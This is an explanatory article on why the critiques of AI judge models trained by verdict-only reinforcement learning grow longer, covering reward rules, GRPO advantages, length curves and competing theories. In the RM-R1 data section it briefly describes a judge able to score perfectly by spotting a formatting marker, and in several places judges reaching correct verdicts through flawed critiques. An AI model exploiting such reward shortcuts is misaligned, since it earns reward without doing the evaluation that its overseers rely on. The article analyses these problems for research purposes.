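# How the critiques of AI judges grow longer during reinforcement learning, and whether the added length helps

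## How a judge is trained on correct verdicts alone

A generative judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. It reads a question and one or more answers, then writes a critique, which is all the text before its verdict. The verdict either picks the better of two answers or scores a single one. Developers use these judges to score benchmarks, where human graders would be slow and expensive, and to supply rewards for training other models. A judge that supplies rewards is called a generative (or reasoning) reward model, to distinguish it from the older scalar reward model, which outputs only a number.

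Since 2025 many developers have trained these judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether the verdict is correct. This reward often makes the critiques grow longer as training proceeds, even though it does not measure length. Longer critiques take more computing time whenever someone uses the judge.

### One question, two answers, a critique and a verdict

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows the whole procedure. A user asks for study notes on the history of the USA. The first answer is a paragraph that twice calls that history "tumultuous and tumultuous" and dates the country's founding to 1775. The second is a numbered list of fourteen dated events, from the founding in 1776 to the 21st Amendment in 1933. JudgeLRM-7B, a judge with 7 billion parameters, wrote several paragraphs about the pair. It called the first answer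 vague and repetitive, corrected the founding date to July 4, 1776, and credited the second with specific and accurate entries. It then gave its verdict, scoring the first answer 2 and the second 9.

All three human annotators who looked at the same pair preferred the second answer, so the judge's verdict was right. A few lines of code can check this by comparing the judge's two scores with the human label, but no such check exists for the judge's written critique.

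A pairwise judge sees two answers together and either names a winner or, like JudgeLRM, scores both. A pointwise judge sees and scores one answer at a time.

### Where the labels come from

People supplied the label for the history question, but human labels are slow to collect, so developers have found substitutes. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 training examples from the JudgeLM dataset, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored both answers. A judge trained on these examples learns to reproduce GPT-4's opinions, including any mistaken ones, which is a reason to also test it on human labels.

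In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of answers without annotators, designing each pair so that one answer was worse. For each of 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a language model wrote a distorted version of the prompt and then answered that version, producing a fluent reply to slightly the wrong question. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that failed to reach the known solution.

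Larger training sets mix these sources. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge, RRM, trained on about 420,000 pairs. Some come from Skywork-Reward, an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o labelled others, and a rule-based checker labelled still others by separating right from wrong answers to questions with known solutions.

A judge can learn the wrong thing from correct labels. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one source, about 30% of the Skywork data, had a particular chat-formatting marker in every rejected answer and in no accepted answer. A judge could have scored perfectly on those pairs by spotting the marker, so the researchers removed the source.

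### The critique goes unscored

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe verdict-only reward as the mainstream way to train generative judges, and they object to it. In one of their examples, a judge compared two answers about the main causes of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge missed these errors, but a verdict-only rule would still give it full reward because it picked the better answer.

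Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human-written critiques of the same pairs of answers in the HelpSteer3 dataset. By their summary, 20 to 30% of correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare in mathematics, because a wrong derivation seldom gives the right number. A judge choosing between two answers, however, is right half the time by guessing.

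Those percentages depend on treating disagreement with the human critique as a flaw. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a critique can differ from a reference and still be valid, so the true rate may be lower. Their more basic point is algebraic and holds either way. The expected verdict reward equals the judge's probability of giving the correct verdict, so two judges with the same probability earn the same expected reward, however different their critiques are.

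Some recent methods do score the critique. Wang and colleagues add a bonus for matching the main points of a human critique, and *EnGRICH* (2026) draws reusable grading criteria from human critiques. Sun and colleagues check whether a critique's claims are sound, cover the important differences and support the verdict. Most of the evidence on length, however, comes from judges whose critiques were not scored during reinforcement learning.

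### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same input several times, and GRPO compares the attempts.

Suppose a judge reads one question with its two answers and writes four critiques. Its word choices are partly random, so the four differ. Three end in the correct verdict and one in the wrong verdict, which gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

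advantage = (reward − group mean) / group spread

The mean here is 0.75, and subtracting it leaves 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. The spread is the standard deviation, that is, the square root of the average squared difference from the mean, which comes to about 0.433. Dividing gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. (Software that computes the standard deviation with three in the denominator instead of four would give 0.5 and −1.5. The pattern is the same.)

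The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the three successful critiques more likely and the failed one less likely. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a critique carries the same advantage, so the words that identified the decisive error get as much credit as those in a stock opening phrase or a repeated remark. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that all correct outputs in a group share one advantage and all incorrect ones share another, so a correct critique gets the same advantage whether it is terse or rambling.

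Two mechanisms limit how much the model changes at each step. In RM-R1, whose settings are typical, a change in a token's probability stops counting toward the objective once the token is 20% more or less likely than before the step, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The objective also divides each critique's total by its number of tokens, which affects critique length.

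When the reward has only two possible values, the advantages depend only on p, the share of critiques in the group that reach the correct verdict. Each correct critique receives √((1−p)/p) and each incorrect one −√(p/(1−p)), so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. RRM samples sixteen critiques for each input. If fifteen are correct and one is incorrect, the incorrect one receives −3.87 and each of the others receives 0.26.

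When all critiques in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) puts it, the optimization signal diminishes. This happens on pairs so easy that the judge never errs. In mathematics it also happens on problems so hard that every attempt fails, and *VeriGate* (2026) finds that learning stalls on those problems. Hard pairs are different, because a guess is right half the time. RM-R1 samples seven critiques for each input, and a judge guessing at random would give seven identical verdicts in only one group out of 64 on average. In the other 63, training would reinforce critiques whose verdicts were right by luck.

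### Four reward rules

JudgeLRM's reward has the most parts, and another of its published examples shows how they are added together. A user asks for help getting an ex-boyfriend back. One answer politely declines and suggests talking to a friend or counselor, while the other contradicts itself and ends with advertisements for a dating site. GPT-4's reference scores are 8 and 4, and the 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM gave 7 and 3.

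Its reward starts with 1.0 for correct formatting. Scores outside the 1-to-10 range would have brought −0.5, and severe formatting errors −1.0. The relation term adds 2.0 because the judge put the two answers in the right order; the wrong order would have subtracted 1.5. The absolute term gives 1.0 for matching both reference scores exactly and 0.6 for the right order with a combined error of at most 2, so it adds 0.6 here. The confidence term adds 0.2 because the order is right and the judge's scores are at least as far apart as GPT-4's. The total is 3.8. A critique from step 500 of training, which matched the reference scores of 8 and 4 exactly, earns the maximum of 4.2.

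Because the reward is graded, critiques in a group can receive different advantages even when all their verdicts are correct. A group made up of only those two critiques would yield advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one of the verdicts had been wrong. The absolute and confidence terms seem to help, since JudgeLRM-7B's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8% without them. But all four terms depend only on the tags and the two numbers, not on the content of the critique.

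J1's main reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, while RM-R1 and RRM give +1 and −1. The two schemes are equivalent in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.58 three times and −1.73, the same as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts, and accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. If their training divided by the group's standard deviation in the usual way, those gaps probably reflect differences between runs more than the change in reward.

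| Judge | Starting model | Main reward | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM (3B, 7B) | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Format, relation, absolute and confidence terms; at most 4.2 | 2,048 |
| J1 (8B, 70B) | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, instruction-tuned | 1 or 0 | 4,096 |
| RM-R1 (7B to 32B) | Qwen2.5 taught with example critiques, or Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1 or −1 | 8,192 |
| RRM (7B to 32B) | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1 or −1 | 8,192 |

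None of these rewards penalizes length, so a critique of 200 tokens and one of 2,000 earn the same reward if they end in the same verdict. The only limit on length is the token cap, the maximum a judge may write. If a critique reaches the cap before stating its verdict, there is no verdict to compare with the label.

### Cold starts and warm starts

The table's second column lists the starting model, which determines how long the first critiques are. A cold start begins reinforcement learning from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which has been trained to follow requests but not to judge. JudgeLRM and J1 both used cold starts. A warm start first trains the model on example critiques.

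RM-R1 tried both a warm start and a cold start. For the warm start, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote example critiques, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 was given the right answers and corrected those critiques. The model imitated the resulting examples, just under 9,000 in all, before reinforcement learning began. The cold-start runs gave 1 point for the right answer and 1 for the right format, so a well-formatted wrong verdict still earned the format point. The warm-started models already followed the format, so their reward did not include that point.

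RRM doesn't fit neatly into either category. It used no example critiques, but it started from models that had learned long step-by-step reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Those models already tended to write at length, though not about judging.

### The benchmarks

Most measurements of these judges use five public test sets:

- PandaLM: about 1,000 pairs of answers that human annotators marked as win, tie or loss.
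- RewardBench: about 3,000 pairs across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with one preferred answer.
- RM-Bench: about 4,000 comparisons in chat, mathematics, code and safety that test whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations): 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, plus 12,700 pairs that have a checkably correct answer.
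- JudgeBench: difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, 350 of them in the portion that J1's developers used, with both answers written by GPT-4o.

Scores on JudgeBench look low beside those on other benchmarks partly because researchers often count an item only if the judge chooses correctly with the two answers in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, compared with 50% on an ordinary pairwise test. Sun and colleagues, for instance, report that the same 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench.

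## What the training records show about critique length

Training software usually logs the average number of tokens per output at each step. A length curve plots that average against training steps. Length growth is any rise in the curve, whether or not the extra text is useful. Length inflation is growth without a matching gain in verdict accuracy, so detecting it requires accuracy data as well as a length curve.

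Many developers of AI judges don't publish a curve showing how critique length changes during training. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy tables for several reinforcement-learning methods but no record of length. The best-documented curves come from JudgeLRM, J1 and RM-R1, all from 2025. A few other judges, including one that judges answers about images, add evidence.

### JudgeLRM: growth at two sizes

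In JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues tracked the length of the thinking and of the whole output. Both grew during training, and the 7-billion-parameter judge wrote more than the 3-billion-parameter one. The two lengths are nearly the same because the verdict is only a pair of scores and almost all the rest of the output is thinking.

Both judges made one pass through the training examples, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. The prompt encouraged some length from the start by asking for a "detailed, step-by-step reasoning process" covering both answers. The paper's text gives no token counts for the curves. Some critiques were probably no longer than 120 tokens, because the developers tried a bonus for reasoning longer than that, which would have been pointless if every critique already exceeded it.

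The two runs differed in learning rate as well as judge size. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, was 0.000001 for the 7B judge and 0.0000003 for the smaller one. The 7B judge may therefore have written more partly because each update changed it more.

The judges' accuracy rose as their critiques grew longer. On PandaLM, agreement with human labels rose from 68.5% to 77.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 64.0% to 78.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

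### J1: a plateau far below the cap

Whitehouse and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter J1 on the same synthetic pairs. Most of the pairwise versions converged on critiques of around 500 tokens. Those versions differed in whether the judge named a winner, scored both answers or did both, but their accuracy on the PPE pairs with checkable answers was almost identical (59.2%, 59.7% and 59.3%).

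The pointwise judge's critiques settled at 300 to 400 tokens, shorter than the pairwise judge's. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the difference to the pointwise judge seeing only one answer, with nothing to compare it to. But ranking two answers takes two pointwise critiques, or 600 to 800 tokens in total, so the pairwise judge writes less per comparison.

J1 could write up to 4,096 tokens, about eight times what the pairwise judges used, so the cap cannot have stopped the growth. The prompt asked for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer. A short version of each fits in 500 tokens. The paper's text gives the level at which length settled but not the starting length, so J1 is better evidence that critique length can stabilize than of how much it grows.

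### RM-R1: one steady rise, and one dip before a rise

RM-R1 (Chen and colleagues) includes length and reward curves for two training runs of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The length cap was 8,192 tokens.

In the cold-start run, critiques lengthened steadily throughout training. The reward dropped sharply near the end, which the developers take as a possible sign of overfitting, where the judge adapts too closely to its training data. In the warm-start run, critiques were longer from the outset because the model had already imitated example critiques. They shortened at first and then gradually lengthened, while the reward rose smoothly.

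These runs don't isolate the effect of the warm start, because the rewards and prompts also differed. Only the cold-start reward included a point for correct formatting. The cold-start prompt gave no guidance on how to structure the reasoning, while the warm-start prompt told the judge to decide first whether the question was a chat or a reasoning task. For chat, the judge had to write weighted grading criteria, justify them and then compare the answers. For reasoning, it had to solve the problem itself before evaluating the answers. A judge that follows those instructions will write more even without training on examples.

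The structured prompt also improved accuracy. In a separate set of runs at 32 billion parameters, a plain cold start scored 89.5% on RewardBench. Adding the structured prompt raised the score to 90.8%, and adding the example critiques as well raised it to 91.4%. About two thirds of the total gain came from the prompt.

### Judges of reasoning problems, images and stories

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge for reasoning problems, starting from an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B. They used about 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics and logical-reasoning questions. For each pair, the judge wrote 32 critiques, 16 with the answers in each order. The training compared critiques both within each order and across the two, which teaches the judge not to favor an answer because of its position. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 49.1% to 56.9%.

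Xu and colleagues also counted the tokens that trained judges wrote on JudgeBench. J4R averaged 270, and the two larger CompassJudger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each averaged 213. RM-R1 judges that started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,622 tokens at 14 billion parameters and 1,792 at 32 billion, at least six times J4R's average. Much of that gap probably comes from what the starting models had learned before reinforcement learning.

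In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both images and text, to pick the best of two to four answers to a question about an image. The models were first trained on long reasoning examples that a text-only model wrote from descriptions of the images and a hint about the right choice. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based 90% on verdict correctness and 10% on formatting.

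Pi and colleagues report that the judge's responses kept getting longer during training. They did not plot length, but they plotted the accuracy and formatting rewards separately. The accuracy reward kept improving, while the formatting reward levelled off or fell after several steps, a difference that a combined reward would have hidden. The outputs that failed on format contained repeated text and reasoning that went on too long or never ended. The researchers attribute this to the base model's limited exposure to long text. Giving zero reward to any response over 1,024 tokens made both rewards rise steadily.

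The same thing may have happened at the end of RM-R1's cold-start run. Its reward was the sum of a format score and a correctness score, so a sudden drop could mean worse verdicts, broken formatting or critiques that reached the length limit before the verdict. Overfitting is only one possible explanation, and plotting the two scores separately would help to distinguish between the causes.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a judge of stories whose outputs shrank during GRPO from more than 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500. The judge was built at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned on examples before GRPO. The proposed explanation is that the models learned that good storytelling doesn't require verbosity, but this doesn't quite fit because they evaluate stories rather than write them. The developers also shaped the reward to encourage exploration, so this is a less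 direct test of what a plain verdict reward does.

### The curves side by side

The accuracy figures below come from different benchmarks, so they are not a ranking of the judges.

| Judge | Start | Direction of length | Level reached | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 3B and 7B | Cold, Qwen2.5 | Rises; 7B above 3B | No token count in the text | PandaLM: 77.7% and 78.3% |
| J1 pairwise, 8B | Cold, Llama 3.1 | Settles | About 500 tokens | RewardBench: 85.7%; JudgeBench: 42.0% |
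| J1 pointwise, 8B | Cold, Llama 3.1 | Settles | 300 to 400 tokens | JudgeBench: 57.7% |
| RM-R1, 14B | Cold, Qwen2.5 | Rises steadily | No plateau | No 14B figure; RewardBench at 32B: 89.5% |
| RM-R1, 14B | Warm, Qwen2.5 | Falls, then rises | No plateau | RewardBench: 88.2% |
| MR. Judge, 3B and 7B | Warm, Qwen2.5-VL | Keeps rising without a length limit | 1,024-token limit added | VL-RewardBench, with the limit: 72.2% and 75.5% |
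| Story judge in *Rewarding Creativity*, 7B to 32B | Warm | Falls | 1,500 to 2,500 tokens | Training reward only: about 1.0 at 32B, 0.3 to 0.5 at 7B and 14B |

### Why the curves differ

Whether critiques grow during training seems to depend a good deal on their starting length. JudgeLRM and the cold-start RM-R1 began from models that had not learned to write long critiques, and both came to write longer ones. The warm-start RM-R1 and the story judge began with long outputs and shortened them, at least at first.

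Results from models that are not judges fit this pattern. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares two families of models under the same kind of reinforcement learning. The Gemma model's responses were extremely short at first, because its earlier training favored concise answers, and they grew longer. The Qwen Math models' responses were redundant and repetitive at first, and they became much shorter.

MR. Judge is an exception, since its outputs grew even though it had learned from long examples. A different exception is a classifier of hateful and propagandistic memes, which, like a judge, earns reward for picking the right label from a small set. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), the classifier's output length stayed largely stable from a cold start, and its reward rose only modestly. On the ArMeme dataset, length fell progressively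 in every version that lacked a term to keep it from falling. So a reward for choosing the right label does not always produce longer reasoning, even from a cold start.

The token cap can also reduce length. An output that reaches the cap before giving its answer gets no reward for correctness, so training discourages the longest outputs. *CodeReasoner* (2025) documents this in a model that reasons about computer code. The model's reasoning was initially long and repetitive, and often exceeded the limit. During GRPO, the share of cut-off responses and the average length both fell, while the reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests a similar reason why the median output length of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training, whether the rewards were clean or deliberately noisy. It contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning grew steadily longer.

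*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many methods for shortening the reasoning of mathematics models train with a limit of around 4,000 tokens, although the base models were trained with limits of 16,000 to 24,000. Some of the shortening may therefore come from the tighter limit and not from the reward. The same caution applies to the story judge, whose critiques started above 3,000 tokens. The token limit can't explain J1's plateau, because J1's critiques were far shorter than their cap.

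J1's plateau may have more to do with the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. J1 and RM-R1 both used the training library verl, but the weight on this penalty was 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter J1 and 0.001 for RM-R1. A stronger penalty keeps next-token probabilities closer to their original values, including the probability of ending the critique, so it should limit changes in length. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 without the penalty, and comparing its critique lengths with those of the standard judge would test this idea directly.

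The training questions differed too. About two thirds of RM-R1's original pool of 72,000 pairs came from sources its developers classed as reasoning, while less than a quarter of J1's pairs were mathematics problems. Most of J1's pairs combined a good answer with an answer to a slightly altered question. A judge may have little more to write once it notices that an answer missed the request, but checking a proof or a program can take many steps, and the critique gets longer as the judge's own solution does.

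The closest parallel to the dip and recovery in the warm-start RM-R1 comes from geometry. *GeometryZero* (2025) reports that response length rose quickly, fell, and then rose again in 7-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO or a variant of it. The paper suggests that the models first cut redundant text as they learn to earn the accuracy reward, and later attempt more complex reasoning. At 1.5 billion parameters, plain GRPO produced no second rise, which the paper attributes to the small model's limited capacity. The same explanation would fit RM-R1 if the judge first trimmed what it had copied from the examples, then developed longer critiques of its own. But the explanation is speculation even for geometry, and testing it would require examining which text disappeared and which came later.

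### What an average can hide

All these curves are easy to misread because average length can change while the typical critique stays the same. Suppose 95% of critiques stay at 500 tokens and 5% run on until an 8,192-token cap. The average then rises by 77%, to about 885 tokens. *MR. Judge* reports endless outputs, so this is a real possibility. The median, which *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* uses, would barely change.

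Average critique length can also fall because the judge becomes more accurate. Suppose critiques with correct verdicts are always 400 tokens long and those with wrong verdicts always 800. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, average length drops from 520 tokens to 460, and the judge appears to have become more concise even though neither kind of critique has become shorter. This could explain some of the early dip in RM-R1's average length.

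Correct and incorrect outputs can also lengthen at different rates. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that the incorrect answers of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model trained on problems with checkable answers, grew longer faster than its correct ones. The shortest quarter of responses grew at about the same pace as the correct ones, so a few very long outputs did not cause all the growth. The result may not carry over to judges, because the model's reward encouraged more thinking when the answer was wrong. Judges' critiques would be easy to separate in the same way, since training already checks every verdict, but the published accounts of JudgeLRM, J1 and RM-R1 describe only averages.

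The horizontal axes are not comparable either, because the batch sizes differ. JudgeLRM's single pass through 100,000 examples in batches of 16 would take about 6,250 steps, while one pass through the 64,000 examples in RM-R1's reinforcement-learning stage, in batches of 1,024, takes about 63. A model whose curve seems to level off after a hundred steps may have trained on more data than one whose curve is still climbing after a thousand.

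Each curve also comes from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed might dip, level off or collapse at a different point.

The models are small and, by late 2026, old. JudgeLRM, J1 and the RM-R1 runs started from models released in 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a J1 with 70 billion parameters, which reached 93.3% on RewardBench, but they describe critique lengths only for the 8-billion version.

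## Why a reward for the verdict can lengthen the critique

A reward that depends only on the verdict can change critique length only by making some critiques more likely than others. Researchers have proposed several ways this could favor long critiques, but disagree about some of them. Most tests used models solving math problems. The most direct test on a judge is the length limit that Pi and colleagues added to MR. Judge, and it concerns a force that shortens critiques.

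### Extra tokens cost nothing

Imagine a judge that writes two kinds of critique, short ones of 200 tokens and long ones of 2,000. The short ones end in the correct verdict 70% of the time and the long ones 72%. If q is the share of critiques that are long, and a correct verdict earns 1, the average reward is

0.72q + 0.70(1 − q) = 0.70 + 0.02q

This rises with q, so training that raises the reward also makes long critiques more common. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, describes an idealized form of this learning with the replicator equation, a classical formula for how competing types spread. Each type of output gains share in proportion to the share it already has and to how far its reward exceeds the average. Long critiques exceed the average by 0.72 − (0.70 + 0.02q), which is 0.02(1 − q), so

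rate of change of q = 0.02 q(1 − q)

This equation does not include the critiques' lengths, 200 and 2,000 tokens, so the long critiques' share would grow just as fast if those critiques ran to 20,000 tokens. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes how fast the share moves but not its direction.

Under this equation, the share of long critiques grows slowly when the gap is small. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 220 units of training time with a gap of 2 percentage points, and 22 units with a gap of 20 points. Detecting a 2-point gap, such as 72% versus 70%, with reasonable confidence also takes about 4,000 critiques of each kind. But one pass through RM-R1's 64,000 training examples, with seven critiques each, produces 448,000 critiques, so a small difference can add up.

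Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the same explanation for mathematics models, which they say write unnecessarily long reasoning for a marginally better chance of a correct solution. Their results show roughly how much the extra tokens help. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model trained with plain GRPO scored 87.2% using 5,788 tokens per answer. A model whose training gave no credit beyond 4,000 tokens scored 86.5% with 1,438, a difference of only three or four problems. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, plain GRPO scored 41.0% against 32.5%, again with nearly four times the tokens, so the extra length was probably worthwhile there. A correctness reward encourages the extra length in both cases, since it includes no penalty for length.

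If long critiques are instead right less often than short ones, the same equation makes them rarer. Averages over many questions can't show which case applies. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,204 tokens on correct MATH500 answers and 10,436 on incorrect ones. Much of that gap could exist because hard questions cause both long answers and mistakes. GRPO compares only outputs written for the same question, so it responds to whether longer attempts do better than shorter ones on that question. The averages published for judges can't show this, so it is unknown whether a judge's longer critiques of the same question are right more or less often than its shorter ones.

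*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely length can follow the reward. The experiment used mathematics problems and replaced the right-or-wrong check with a continuous score that favored short answers, even among equally correct ones. When this bias was left in, answers became 35% shorter during training. As more of it was removed, the change in length became a 4% drop, then a 13% rise, and finally a 34% rise. A verdict reward has no length term, so it can depend on length only through accuracy.

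### Re-checking shares the credit

GRPO gives every token in a critique the same advantage, including tokens the judge writes after it has settled on a verdict. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this could increase redundant re-checking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and rewarded only correct answers and correct format. A program read each output one sentence at a time and marked the first sentence, k\*, at which it could extract a correct answer.

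Their formula for the contribution of one output to the training update is, in simplified form,

(A / Z) × (push from sentences up to k\* + push from sentences after k\*)

where A is the advantage and Z is the number of units of reasoning in the output. One value of A multiplies both parts. The formula is an approximation that leaves out GRPO's limits on how far each token's probability can move.

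Shared credit makes re-checking more common only if re-checking appears more often in correct critiques than in incorrect ones. In a group of four critiques, for example, three might be correct, with an advantage of 0.58 each, and one wrong, with an advantage of −1.73. If all four end with a re-check, the credit for re-checking adds up to zero. If only two of the correct critiques contain one, the total is +1.15, and re-checking becomes more common.

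Wei and colleagues found that, among outputs for the same problem, successful ones repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. Words related to checking then became more common during training, both before and after k\*, the point where the model finds the answer, while accuracy improved. The increase before k\* may be useful because the model is still looking for the answer. It is less clear why successful outputs repeat the answer more. One possibility is that a model that finds the answer early has room left to go over it, while a failing model is still searching when it stops.

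The same pattern is harder to identify in a judge. In mathematics k\* is a meaningful boundary, but a judge may lean toward the correct verdict in its first sentence by luck, or revise its verdict for good reasons. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a judge comparing two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish. It first leans toward answer B because A is cut off. Then it writes "But wait" and notes that the dish typically uses kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce that only A includes, which changes its assessment. Under shared credit, a "But wait" that changes nothing gets just as much reinforcement if the critique ends with the correct verdict.

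### Lucky guesses add noise

Because a judge has only two verdicts to choose from, training reinforces many critiques whose verdicts were right by chance. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It is right on 40% plus half of the other 60%, which makes 70%. Lucky guesses are then 0.30/0.70, or 43%, of its correct verdicts. Under this model, the lucky share for a judge with accuracy p is (1 − p)/p, which is still 11% at 90% accuracy.

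When a judge guesses the right verdict, its whole critique gets a positive advantage. This doesn't favor length on average, because long critiques are as likely as short ones to end in a correct guess. But guessing adds noise, which can make critiques longer or shorter in a single training run. A chance shift in length can persist because the updated judge writes the next critiques.

### The dispute over dividing by length

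GRPO, as DeepSeek published it, sums the terms for all the tokens in an output, divides by the number of tokens, and then averages over the group. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes how, as a side effect, this division makes each token in a long output produce a smaller update than a token in a short one.

If six critiques in a group of eight are correct, each of the two wrong ones has an advantage of −√(6/2), or −1.73. This advantage is divided by the critique's length, so each token receives −0.0173 in a wrong critique of 100 tokens and −0.00173 in one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer critique only a tenth as strongly. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, removes the division by length for this reason. It also removes the division by the group's spread. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO has smaller biases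 but noisier updates.

The table shows what each of the two wrong critiques would contribute under three rules, with the advantage held at −1.73 to isolate the effect of length. It uses a fixed divisor of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO and a pool of only these two critiques for pooled averaging.

| Rule | Per token, 100-token critique | Per token, 1,000-token critique | Total for each critique |
|---|---|---|---|
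| Divide by each output's own length (GRPO) | −0.0173 | −0.00173 | −1.73 and −1.73 |
| Divide by a fixed number (Dr. GRPO) | −0.00173 | −0.00173 | −0.173 and −1.73 |
| Pool all tokens and average once | −0.00157 | −0.00157 | −0.157 and −1.57 |

Division by length has the opposite effect on correct outputs, because each token of a short correct critique is reinforced more strongly than each token of a long one. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports this effect in a model that finds objects in crowded images, where a complete output has to be long. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the larger updates to their tokens pushed the model toward listing fewer objects. The developers used Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor to remove that push.

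#### The reply by Fatemi and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues object that the Dr. GRPO argument accounts only for the denominator. A longer output has a larger divisor, but it also has more tokens to add up. In the table's first row, for example, 1,000 tokens at −0.00173 give the same total as 100 tokens at −0.0173.

The GRPO prolixity theorem gives a different explanation. Every completed output ends with a special token that stops the writing, and this token receives the same advantage as the output's other tokens. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability of stopping at that point, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing. If the advantage is positive, stopping there becomes more likely. A further theorem shows that when two correct outputs have equal advantages, the shorter one usually gets stronger reinforcement on its first token. That result relies on the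 division by length, so the two explanations differ more on the mechanism than on the direction. In both, wrong outputs encourage length and correct ones encourage brevity.

The prolixity theorem concerns only the final token, however. A long wrong critique also contains hundreds of places where the judge could have stopped and didn't, and the same negative advantage makes those decisions to continue less likely. A simplified judge shows how the two effects combine. Suppose it stops after each token with a fixed probability of 1/500, so that its critiques average 500 tokens. Before any division by length, a critique of T tokens with advantage A changes the log-odds of stopping in proportion to

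A × (1 − T/500)

A wrong critique of 100 tokens, with an advantage of A = −1.73, gives a push of −1.38, so later critiques get longer. A wrong critique of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage gives a push of +1.73, so later critiques get shorter. Dividing by T changes the sizes of these pushes but not their signs. A negative advantage therefore doesn't always favor longer outputs, though this is only a rough guide because a real model can learn to stop at some places and not at others.

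The advantages in a GRPO group also add up to zero. Suppose a group has two correct critiques, one short and one long, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, one short and one long, each with an advantage of −1. The advantages cancel at each length, whether or not the algorithm divides by length. Critiques can grow steadily under either rule only if length is linked to correctness.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it could never solve, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that compares each output's reward with a learned prediction of it. Every output earned a reward of −0.5, and the outputs grew longer as the training loss fell. GRPO can't reproduce this result because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which turns a constant penalty into zero. The −1 that RM-R1 and RRM give for a wrong verdict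 therefore doesn't have this effect.

On problems that the model sometimes solved, accuracy rose and length fell under both algorithms. Judging looks more like this case, since even a guess gets a hard pair right half the time. If so, critiques should shrink, but those of JudgeLRM and the cold-start RM-R1 grew. This may be because the mathematics models, unlike the two judges, had learned to write thousands of tokens before this training began.

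#### What the division does to the update

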